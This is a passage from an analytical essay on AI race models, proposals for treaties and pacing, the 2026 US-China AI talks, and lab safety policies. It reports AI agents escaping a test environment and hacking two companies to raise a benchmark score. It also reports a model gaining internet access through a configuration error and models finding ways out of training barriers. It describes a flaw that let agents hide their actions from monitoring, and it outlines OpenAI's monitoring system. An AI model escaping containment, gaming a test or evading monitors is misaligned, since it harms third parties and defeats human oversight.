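- Pausing is the best reply to a pausing rival if C is at least (W/0.3)(1 − exp(−B)) − 1, which is 0.76 here.
- Pausing is the best reply to a racing rival if C is at least (0.85W/0.3)(exp(B) − 1) − 1, which is 2.16 here.

A lead can produce the mixed outcome from the first section, in which the leader pauses and the laggard races. Roussel and colleagues call this "subversion". Suppose C is 1.5 and one state would win 80 percent of the time when both made the same choice. Racing while the leader pauses raises the laggard's chance of winning from 20 to 35 percent. At this value of C, equal rivals could agree to pause, but a leader and laggard with these odds would need C to be above about 1.8. This result counts against the hope that a Western lead will make a joint slowdown easier.

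C is how much worse a state considers losing control of AI than losing the race safely, on a scale where losing safely is worth 0 and W is 1. A government that thinks Chinese domination would be as bad as losing control of AI has a C of 0, so it races. Much of the dispute between people who want to win and people who want a moratorium is about the size of C.

The result for C = 3 also depends on the model's loose definition of "pause", under which a state that pauses alone can still win. If that state stopped completely, its payoff would be −0.45, compared with −0.03 if it raced. States that stop completely would need the trust or inspections that the model was meant to do without.

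Roussel and colleagues believe that governments increasingly see losing control as costly. They cite the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which more than 30,000 people signed; the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's AI safety summit that year; and President Biden's executive order on AI, which Donald Trump has since revoked. Worry among scientists and voters has clearly grown, but these examples are weaker evidence of what leaders in Washington and Beijing would give up.

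### Would arms control fit AI?

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the Perry World House collection, put AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Nuclear technology is fairly separate from the rest of a country's economy and army, so inspectors could visit nuclear plants without learning much about the country's other forces. But a bank and an army can use the same AI model. To find out what it was for, inspectors would have to see the code, the training data and how people used it, and few governments would allow that.

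Vaynman and Volpe's objection is strongest against an agreement that limits military AI but not civilian AI. MIRI's draft avoids part of this problem by limiting every large training run, whatever its purpose, so inspectors would mainly need to know how much computing took place. They would still have to check what the chips at declared sites were doing, which could expose secrets. Vaynman and Volpe also assume that the major powers will reach each milestone at about the same time. Someone who expects one state to pull far ahead would accept more intrusive inspections to prevent that.

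Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies. Its members would make military systems recognisable, for instance by requiring special hardware or watermarks that others can verify. Companies might join to keep government contracts or access to valuable markets. The cartel could reduce suspicion about weapons, but it wouldn't stop anyone from building superintelligence.

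Two other contributors disagree about whether slowing down would help. Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is the uncertain period before AGI, when governments may misjudge each other. She therefore thinks a faster and more open race could be safer, and a long moratorium might prolong the danger. Miles Brundage thinks speed itself causes the danger, because rivals cut corners on safety and security.

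### Building it together

Rivals could also merge their projects. A 2023 proposal by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis for a Multinational AGI Consortium would let one international body develop advanced AI, while its members banned such work everywhere else. The plan combines a joint laboratory with a treaty, so it needs the same inspections as MIRI's draft. Both sides would give up less under Stafford and Trager's bargain, in which a leader shares older discoveries with a laggard that stops racing, because each keeps its own institutions.

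A joint project removes the race only if every serious competitor joins. Mueller suggests that even a multinational group without China might reassure Beijing, if Chinese leaders expected America's allies to restrain Washington. But the 2013 model of competing teams shows how a partial merger could fail to reduce the risk. When nobody knows any racer's capability, the chance of disaster in the model is 1 − µ/(en), where e is enmity and n is the number of racers. With three states, µ = 1 and enmity of 0.6, the risk is 44 percent. If two of them merge and enmity stays the same, it falls to 17 percent. If the third sees the merger as an alliance against it and enmity rises to 0.9, the risk stays at 44 percent.

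If all the racers merged, the new organisation would have no rival and could take as much time as it wanted. Its members would have to agree on who controls what it builds, and a member that expected to be outvoted might keep its own secret project.

### Where strategists disagree

Several people hold more than one of the positions below. For example, Aschenbrenner wants a lead partly to allow time for safety, and Amodei has since asked the whole industry to coordinate its pace. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* rejects a sprint to AGI but still calls for the United States to do well in a "marathon" to spread AI through its economy.

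| Position | Holder | Belief on which it turns | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win | Leopold Aschenbrenner | A modest lead in superintelligence would decide any war, and no treaty between equals would hold | Good reason to think that nuclear deterrence would survive |
| Lead in order to slow down | Dario Amodei | A few years' lead is enough to make AI safe, and the leader will use it for that | Evidence that control will take decades, or that leaders spend their lead on speed |
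| Deter | Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang | Rivals can see and disrupt each other's projects in time | Training that no longer needs large, visible data centres |
| Ban by treaty | MIRI's governance team | No leader will learn to control superintelligence soon enough, and inspectors can track the chips | A reliable method of control, or large stocks of chips that nobody can find |
| Reject the race story | Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh | China is not racing to AGI, and American talk of a race could make it start | The Chinese state giving one laboratory most of its best chips |

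## Calls for a slower pace and the US-China talks of 2026

The plans for sabotage and treaties came from outside the companies that build the most capable AI. In July 2026, employees of those companies publicly asked for a way to slow down.

### The July letter

On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. A week later, employees of the leading laboratories published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". A copy of the signatory list that GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) made on 28 July has 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous. The original list later passed 1,300 entries. Dario Amodei and several OpenAI researchers signed.

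The signatories believed that their companies were close to automating AI research, and that AI's abilities might then grow faster than anyone's understanding of it. According to The Decoder, they also wrote that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

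The open letter from frontier lab employees asked for the ability to pace AI development, not for an immediate slowdown. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, strongly endorsed the request and stressed that it concerned only preparation. The Decoder noted that the signatories disagreed among themselves. As with the Asilomar principles, modest wording helped attract many signatures. An employee's signature does not commit the employer, but OpenAI issued its own statement saying that the world might at some point need to pace AI's progress.

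Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the situation in the letter as a prisoner's dilemma, but the pressure the signatories describe is just as consistent with a stag hunt. The difference matters because reliable inspection may be enough to hold a company back in a stag hunt, while a prisoner's dilemma would require penalties or binding limits.

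American officials could already delay particular products. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic had suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 after officials judged that it had similar capabilities. But restricting who may use a finished model doesn't necessarily stop its developer from using it to build the next one, which was what worried the signatories.

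### Amodei's three steps

In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) went further than the letter and called for slower progress now. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. His second was the attack on Hugging Face, in which a swarm of agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

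He proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators lasting access like that of an employee. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its rivals did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, because it is legally difficult for competitors to coordinate.
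3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as that is possible and with proper attention to the difficulty of checking compliance.

The evaluators matter most for the other two steps, because a company can't rely on a limit unless it can see its rivals keeping it. Amodei's precedent is banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors inside a bank. In Askell and colleagues' terms, evaluators mainly raise trust between companies. They do less to reduce what a company gains by defecting alone, so the limits have to come from the second step.

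Under pacing, as Amodei defines it, companies would take enough time to make each system safe, and the evaluators would confirm that they had, without stopping training or technical progress. He thought a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little because the models were too weak to deceive anybody or act coherently in the world, and he compared studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria. He now thinks an extra year or two, spent well, could greatly reduce the risk. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's discussion of safety research had pointed towards this argument for pausing late.

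### China and the lead

The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wants to slow AI development, but would not accept a slowdown that let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies. He therefore wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, protect models better against theft and act against unauthorised distillation.

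He needs these measures because a slowdown by the leading side alone can gain at most as much time as its lead before the other side catches up. Suppose the American laboratories are eight months ahead and halve their speed, while the Chinese ones carry on as before. After 16 months the Americans have made eight months of progress and the Chinese have made 16, so they are level. The Americans have reached that point eight months later than they would have at full speed. Any other reduction in speed gives the same delay.

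Amodei's estimate of the lead in early 2025 and Asia Society's shorter one are both less than "an extra year or two". To gain that much time, he would need chip controls to lengthen the lead considerably, or China to slow down as well. Chinese laboratories would slow down automatically only if they depended heavily on distilling American models, and nobody has shown that they do.

In a departure from the entente strategy of 2024, Amodei's essay proposes that the democracies limit their own speed and try to coordinate with China during the race rather than once they are far ahead. In January he had argued that nobody could enforce an agreement with the autocracies to stop. By September he was treating enforcement as a hard problem worth working on, though for an agreement on pace rather than a halt.

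Amodei still wants to stay ahead. In a 2026 essay on two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic insisted that democracies must lead in AI and should not help the Chinese Communist Party catch up. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" and restated his third step as coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". He also outlined legislation requiring risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a paced frontier.

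In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agreed that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he found Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger "more asserted than demonstrated". He asked how a small advantage in models turns into military domination, and why factories, energy and minerals count for so little. He added that if AI became powerful enough to outweigh these, there would be little reason to assume that the United States could still control it. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objected that Anthropic races to superintelligence so that it can set an example on safety, and that this draws others into both races.

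### Who agreed to slow down

Sam Altman wrote that he agreed with Amodei on the need to pace the frontier, and promised that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, answered "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither reply fully endorses the plan. Altman matched the plan's first step, and Musk's reply contains no policy. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also expressed support, according to the newsletter writer Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

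These executives were still raising money to go faster. xAI had raised $20 billion to speed up its infrastructure and AI development, and Anthropic had confidentially filed the first papers for a possible stock market listing. Alberto mentions a cynical reading of the essay as marketing for that listing. Outsiders can at least check the promise of evaluators, and by November Anthropic had begun working with evaluators.

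President Trump refused, replying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto. *Trump hails 'truly great friendship' with Xi* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that on 24 September, as Xi Jinping began a state visit to Washington, Trump wrote of AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and claimed that this was China's position too. His administration was less hostile to oversight than to limits on speed. Amodei notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommended steps similar to embedded evaluators.

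The Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper quoted by Alberto, rejected Amodei's proposal as an attempt to curb China's AI through technological barriers and preserve Washington's monopoly on the most advanced technology. This was not a formal government reply, but the complaint has some basis. In Stafford and Trager's model, the laggard receives technology in return for stopping. Amodei's plan instead asks China to coordinate on pace while the United States withholds chips from China and tries to make American models harder to copy. His 2024 essay had at least offered adversaries a share of the benefits.

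### The September agreement in two versions

The two governments had been moving towards talks since Trump's visit to Beijing in May. Afterwards Beijing confirmed a formal dialogue on AI, and South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) reported that both sides feared misuse of AI by terrorists and criminal gangs. Trade officials met in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September. Before the summit, they discussed sharing information about AI risks and giving early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*.

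Each government published its own account of what the leaders had agreed. The White House published a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), on 25 September. Yeni Şafak's *China, US agree on tariff cuts for $30B in goods* includes its points on AI. Xinhua published the Chinese list of results a day later in *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

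| | White House | Xinhua |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | to discuss risks and benefits | to exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next session | by November 2026 | in November 2026 |
| Incidents | a bilateral channel | a bilateral communication channel |
| Wording | both sides agree to say "super intelligence" for applicable technologies | no such agreement listed |

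Trump has been trying to rebrand AI as "superintelligence", so the American name doesn't mean that the two governments are negotiating over superintelligence in the strategists' sense. The American and Chinese versions are nearly the same in substance, and both are thin. Neither mentions a limit on training, a safety standard or an inspection.

China's commerce ministry added that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng would set up the dialogue within the existing trade talks, and that the first session had already taken place, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. This arrangement gives AI a regular meeting and two senior officials, but either side could use safety as a bargaining point in negotiations over tariffs and chips. Xinhua also reported that the two militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon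 as possible.

In public, Xi told Trump that competition should be "a race of catching up with one another", not a contest with a winner and a loser, and that AI must always stay under human control. In the race models' terms, Xi was describing low enmity, though this description also suits a country that is behind and wants to buy its rival's chips.

### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again for about an hour on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. The same day, a new American rule came into force to stop Chinese firms from using advanced AI chips in other countries' data centres. It required licences for shipping such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempted companies based in the United States. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that neither Trump's opening remarks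 nor the Chinese account of the meeting mentioned AI chips.

The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. The Chinese account included promises of more cooperation on AI and a plan of action for stable relations. The most specific result comes from Bessent, who told CNBC the next day that the leaders had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) gives a fuller wording, that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". In Xinhua's more general account, Xi called on both countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

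If both governments keep to Bessent's version, it would address one danger that Rendall and colleagues describe, a nuclear state that lets software decide when to launch. But it does not define a major action, and it would be hard to verify for the reasons Vaynman and Volpe give. It also concerns only how armies use AI, so laboratories could develop AI as fast as before.

Bessent's other remarks show that the talks had barely changed the competition. The week before the summit, he complained that the Commerce Department was too slow to restrict exports of certain Nvidia chips to China, and afterwards he told CNBC that the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips. Trump told the summit that the United States led the world in superintelligence, needed to be careful about the technology's "bad elements", and opposed any globalist regulation that might control or restrain it, according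 to Interfax-Ukraine (2026). The two leaders planned to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami in December, a few weeks before their trade truce was due to end on 10 January 2027.

### What a warning channel can do

The agreed channel could help when one country's AI does damage in the other, as OpenAI's agents did to two American companies. Suppose agents on American servers damage a Chinese power network, and Beijing thinks there is a 30 percent chance that Washington ordered it. Washington calls to say it was an accident. If Washington would make that call 95 percent of the time after a real accident and 60 percent of the time after a deliberate attack, Beijing should lower its estimate only to about 21 percent. If Washington also had to hand over records, and could fake them only 10 percent of the time after a deliberate attack, the estimate would fall to about 4 percent. These numbers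 are invented, but the channel's value depends on how hard its messages are to fake. Neither government has described what a message would have to contain.

The channel doesn't directly change what either country gains by going faster, but it could make speed more attractive. In the RAND model of Abraham and colleagues, the cost of hurrying, c, includes war. With c at 3, as in the earlier example, hurrying alone is worth 5 and mutual caution 6. If better communication lowered c to 1.8, hurrying alone would be worth 6.2, and the stag hunt would become a prisoner's dilemma. But two countries that were already hurrying would each expect 4.2 instead of 3. Neither government had offered to hold back in 2026, so this benefit probably matters more than the added temptation to hurry alone.

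The dialogue could eventually do more than the channel. The think tank IFP, which had opposed the H20 exports, recommended that Washington use the dialogue to write joint guidelines with China on the risks of rapid growth in AI's abilities and to prepare ways to verify an agreement. That would give the July signatories some of the tools they asked for. Verification would require each side to know roughly how much computing power the other has. American licences for chips shipped to third countries would supply part of that information, but they would not cover the chips Huawei makes.

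## What the early models predicted and what happened

The first race modellers wrote between 2009 and 2016, before any company sold a general-purpose chatbot. By November 2026 there was enough evidence to check some of their claims. Armstrong and colleagues mostly made conditional predictions, such as that adding teams raises the danger if nothing else changes. Shulman and Armstrong, and also Tomasik, said more about what states would do.

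| Prediction | Made by | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| A racer with close rivals gives up safety | Armstrong and colleagues | Borne out for what companies promise, unclear for what they do |
| The most optimistic or cavalier racers take the lead | Shulman and Armstrong | Untestable so far |
| People can't supervise fast AI in detail | Shulman and Armstrong | Borne out |
| More teams mean more danger | Armstrong and colleagues | Teams multiplied, but the effect on danger is untestable |
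| Danger grows as teams learn where they stand | Armstrong and colleagues | Untestable, with some evidence against |
| Racers cut fewer corners when skill matters more than haste | Armstrong and colleagues | Untestable |
| The first to finish can dominate everyone else | Shulman and Armstrong | Untestable until somebody finishes |
| Governments take over the leading projects | Tomasik | Contradicted so far |

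### Shorter safety tests

The most direct report of a company trading safety for speed came in April 2025, when the Financial Times wrote that OpenAI had cut the time for safety-testing its models from months to days. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) notes that a former OpenAI researcher had recently warned of arms-race dynamics. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that testers had six months with GPT-4 in 2023 and sometimes less than a week by 2025. Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) says the Financial Times spoke to eight people familiar with the testing, who also described fewer resources and less thorough work. All three articles repeat the Financial Times report, so they count as one piece of evidence.

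Four days later OpenAI published a new version of its Preparedness Framework, its own rules for dangerous models. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives a more innocent reason for quick tests. OpenAI could now improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so it had built automated tests to keep up, while retaining slower expert reviews to check them. A small update to a model that testers already know needs less work than GPT-4 did. That would explain shorter tests, but not why people doing the testing thought it had become less thorough.

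The new rules in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* include a clause on "marginal risk" that lets the company lower its safeguards if another developer releases a highly dangerous system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

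This is milder than the 2013 model, where each team undercuts the others and safety can fall to zero. Suppose safeguards run from 0 to 1, OpenAI is at 0.8 and a careless rival releases a dangerous system at 0.3. OpenAI could then drop to just above 0.3 if it judged that the overall risk would hardly change. If every developer had the same clause, safeguards could fall towards the level of the least careful one but no lower. The clause only permits a cut, so it shows that OpenAI expected pressure from rivals, not that it gave way.

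### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic published the first company framework for catastrophic AI risks in September 2023. It said it would pause the development and deployment of its models if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before they reached the next level of capability. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of the research organisation GovAI, describes how the promise weakened. In 2023 a footnote allowed Anthropic to loosen its rules only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. From October 2024 Anthropic could do so if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped the pledge.

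Anthropic blamed competition for its decision to ease its safety restrictions. One executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The company's statement to Business Insider cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and responsible developers would no longer be able to do safety research.

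This is the best evidence for the 2013 prediction, because a leading developer gave its rivals as the reason for promising less. However, Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so it was acting on a forecast. It also had a reason unrelated to rivals. Under the old rules, admitting that a model had become dangerous could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause, which gave the company a motive not to admit it. Anthropic also kept all its existing safeguards and weakened only its promises about future ones, such as security strong enough to stop state hackers from stealing a model. Williams and Freund had doubted that Anthropic would pause, so they saw little practical loss.

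Anthropic replaced the pledge with commitments that depend on its competitors. They apply to "highly capable" models, meaning roughly those that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. It will stop delaying once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
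- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their safety, and delay if necessary.
- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

Anthropic's promise about a lead resembles the 2013 model's result for public capabilities, in which the front-runner is only as careful as its lead allows. Its promise to match careful competitors is how a player behaves in a stag hunt. Neither promise applies if a rival is close and possibly careless, which is the most dangerous situation in the race models. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it might pause in other cases too, but it now says only that it would "strongly consider" doing so, which is much weaker than its 2023 pledge.

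Anthropic's loosening of its safety framework in 2024 and 2026 resembles one team's part in the ratchet that Armstrong and colleagues predicted, in which teams gradually cut safety in response to one another. But companies have also copied each other's caution. Eleven others adopted frameworks like Anthropic's after 2023, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union drew on them. Williams and Freund now worry that some of those companies will copy Anthropic's weaker promise without the risk reports and public safety goals it added to compensate.

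Anthropic's history also bears on Shulman and Armstrong's claim that the most optimistic or cavalier racers would take the lead. By 2026 Anthropic, the first company to make such a pledge, was valued at about as much as OpenAI, so caution hadn't ruined it, but it had also become less cautious. Competition might therefore favour carelessness by changing companies' policies, without any careful company dropping out. The claim can't be tested for now, because nobody knows how Anthropic would have done if it had kept the pledge.

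### Why OpenAI stopped training

In the same year, OpenAI stopped some of its most important work while its rivals carried on, which Anthropic's executive had called senseless. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused the use of its most advanced models in research clusters for tasks that could run code or reach the internet. It then paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI said its stricter security had caused significant costs and delays to its research.

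In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training restarted on 1 October. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes moving this work into offline environments and using its strongest models to test the barriers. The models found ways to escape, which OpenAI then closed. OpenAI also shelved a planned release that year, and Anthropic paused some of its training environments.

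Incidents explain these pauses much better than anything rivals did. The August pause followed the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that OpenAI's Astra model might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability, the highest in the company's framework. The September pause followed the model's escape. The 2013 model can't represent either event, because its teams learn nothing new after choosing their safety levels. The pauses count against a strong reading of the 2013 model, in which competition only ever drives safety down, but they fit a weaker one, in which rivals make a company less careful than it would be alone and an accident can still make it more careful.

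The pauses, of two weeks and 11 days, were also shorter than even the shortest estimate of the Chinese lag. OpenAI's main American rivals were closer, so it took a larger risk of falling behind them. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, which shows that close rivals can also cooperate on safety, at least when it takes neither of them much time.

It is unclear from the reports whether competition caused the weaknesses that made the pauses necessary. A hurried developer would leave gaps like these, but so might a careful one working with new technology. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, found several weaknesses when they reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in 2026, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training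 after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

OpenAI's repairs support the prediction by Shulman and Armstrong that people couldn't supervise fast AI in detail. Automated classifiers now check each piece of text that a monitored OpenAI model produces and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. People usually get involved only when the system reports a likely breach. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, the company expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI also expects AI models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models.

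### People playing a race game

Nobody can observe how careful OpenAI or Anthropic would have been without rivals. Comparing a company with its own past doesn't solve this, because too much changed at once. Between 2023 and 2025, OpenAI's competitors, models and automated tests all improved, and any of these changes could have shortened its testing.

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed the choices of 338 people from 172 pairs recruited online. Each person played a company racing against another. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development without knowing the other's current choice, but they could see all earlier choices and who was ahead.

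The rules encouraged players to rush. A Safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an Unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and earned 1.4 units more in that round, whatever the other player did. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each further round, so the average length was nine. The player who had gone furthest won 100 units, and players who tied shared the prize. A winner or tied player then risked a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the game. The risk was proportional to the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

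The table shows what a player could expect to earn in a nine-round race if both players made the same choice in every round. These figures follow from the rules.

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival | Both Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 |

When the maximum risk is 10 percent, Unsafe is better whatever the rival does. At 60 percent, the game is a stag hunt, and a player should choose Safe only if the rival is more than about 68 percent likely to choose it too. At 90 percent, a 3 percent chance that the rival will choose Safe is enough. The table simplifies the problem because real players could change their choices between rounds, but it suggests that people should be much more careful at 90 percent than at 60.

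Fernández Domingos and Han expected this too and registered the prediction before they ran the experiment, but they found no difference between the two groups. Their prediction that people who like risk would choose Unsafe more often also failed. They later added the 10 percent group to test a prediction of their own model.

They then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that players copied unsafe behaviour. When two players were level, a player who had just chosen Safe was more likely to choose Unsafe next if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. In the fullest version of the analysis, the odds rose by about 80 percent, which would turn a 50 percent chance into roughly 65 percent.

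The evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe choices, is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead lowered a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This effect was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. For a player who had just chosen Unsafe while the rival chose Safe, the estimates instead link a bigger lead to slightly more Unsafe play.

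The experiment doesn't test the main prediction of the race models, because every player had a rival. To test it, researchers would need to compare pairs of rivals with people developing a technology alone, or vary how much a player loses when the rival wins. A setback also hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas an AI disaster in the 2013 model harms every team. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge both limits, and warn that the patterns they report are associations found after their original predictions failed. The best-supported pattern is still relevant to real laboratories, since both OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's new policy make a company's safety depend on what its rivals do.

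### More teams and what they know

Armstrong and colleagues recommended merging teams, but on the whole the opposite happened. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Elon Musk, who had helped to found OpenAI, started xAI in 2023. Google merged its two main AI laboratories that year, but both already belonged to the same company. Twelve companies had safety frameworks by early 2026, which is a rough minimum for the number of serious developers. The count includes some companies that were far behind the leaders and leaves out those without a framework.

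The model gives some idea of how this growth might affect the risk of disaster. With public capabilities, µ = 1 and full enmity, going from five teams to twelve raises the chance of disaster from 83 to 92 percent, so each new team adds less risk when there are already several.

Nobody can check the size or even the direction of this effect. Serious incidents became more frequent as the number of developers grew, but AI systems also became far more capable, and a weak chatbot could not have broken into Hugging Face however careless its developers were. To separate the two causes, researchers would need another industry with similar technology and fewer companies.

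The prediction about information is hard to test for a different reason. The 2013 race model does not include teams that know a lot about what their rivals sell and much less about what they are still building, as AI laboratories now do. Tomasik observed in 2013 that most AI research seemed to take place in public, but that changed as the research became valuable. In 2023, OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size and how the company had trained it. Public tests still let anybody compare the models that companies release.

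Anthropic's policy gives some reason to doubt the 2013 model's prediction that teams are most careful when they know nothing about anyone's capability. Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable AI model only if it has good evidence about its competitors, and it says it will often lack that evidence. Ignorance about rivals looks more dangerous than it did in 2013 because it releases the company from this promise, whereas the teams in the 2013 model had no promises that depended on what others were doing.

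### Money against haste

In the 2013 model, teams cut fewer corners on safety when capability matters more to winning, but each team gets its capability at random and cannot change it. Since then, companies have bought much of their capability in the form of chips.

Money now matters more than cutting corners on safety when rich and poor competitors race. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds 20 percent to the computing needed for the work it covers, so a rival with the same chips and no monitoring could do 20 percent more of that work. The largest American companies plan to spend nine times as much as Alibaba, which could not close that gap by skipping safety tests.

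Between American laboratories with similar budgets, 20 percent of some computing work or a few weeks of testing could decide which has the best model that month. Reports that OpenAI shortened its tests are consistent with this. µ may therefore vary across the race, and the temptation to cut corners may be strongest among closely matched competitors near the front. Cutting corners can also increase capability, because a company that releases a product sooner earns money for more chips sooner. The 2013 model leaves this out, so it may underestimate the incentive to cut corners.

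To measure µ itself, someone would have to know how much further ahead a company would be if it had done less safety work, and companies don't publish that even when they know.

### One finish line

No AI has given anyone the overwhelming lead that Shulman and Armstrong thought an intelligence explosion might bring, so that prediction can't be tested yet. The contest so far has looked more like a series of short races. The top score on an index of model abilities kept by Epoch AI, a research institute, changed hands 17 times from February 2024 to June 2026, or about once every seven weeks. Losing the top place has been bearable, since companies that lost it went on selling products and raising money.

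Repetition matters for the race models because a company that expects to race again next month can reward or punish its rivals. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors makes sense only in a repeated contest. But every few weeks a company can also gain a little by skipping a test. People who expect an intelligence explosion can reply that the early rounds are a poor guide to the last one, since a seven-week lead would matter much more once AI did most of the research.

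### Government takeover

Tomasik expected governments to seize the leading AI project, or at least to work closely with its owner. He quoted Sam Altman, who thought that once governments got serious about superhuman AI, they were "likely to out-resource any private company."

No government had taken over a leading laboratory by November 2026, and private companies were spending heavily instead. The four largest American spenders planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, roughly 2 percent of American economic output. Even if only a quarter of that went to AI, it would be a larger share of the economy than the Manhattan Project took in 1944.

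The American government has instead influenced the AI companies from outside, through export controls, delayed releases and the voluntary accord of September 2026. It does work with them, so the milder half of what Tomasik expected has partly come true.

Tomasik also thought governments might temporarily ban private AI development once they recognised the danger. President Trump refused even to slow it. But Tomasik gave no date for these predictions, and one of his exceptions was that AI might improve too suddenly for governments to react. If that happens, companies will still be running the leading projects.
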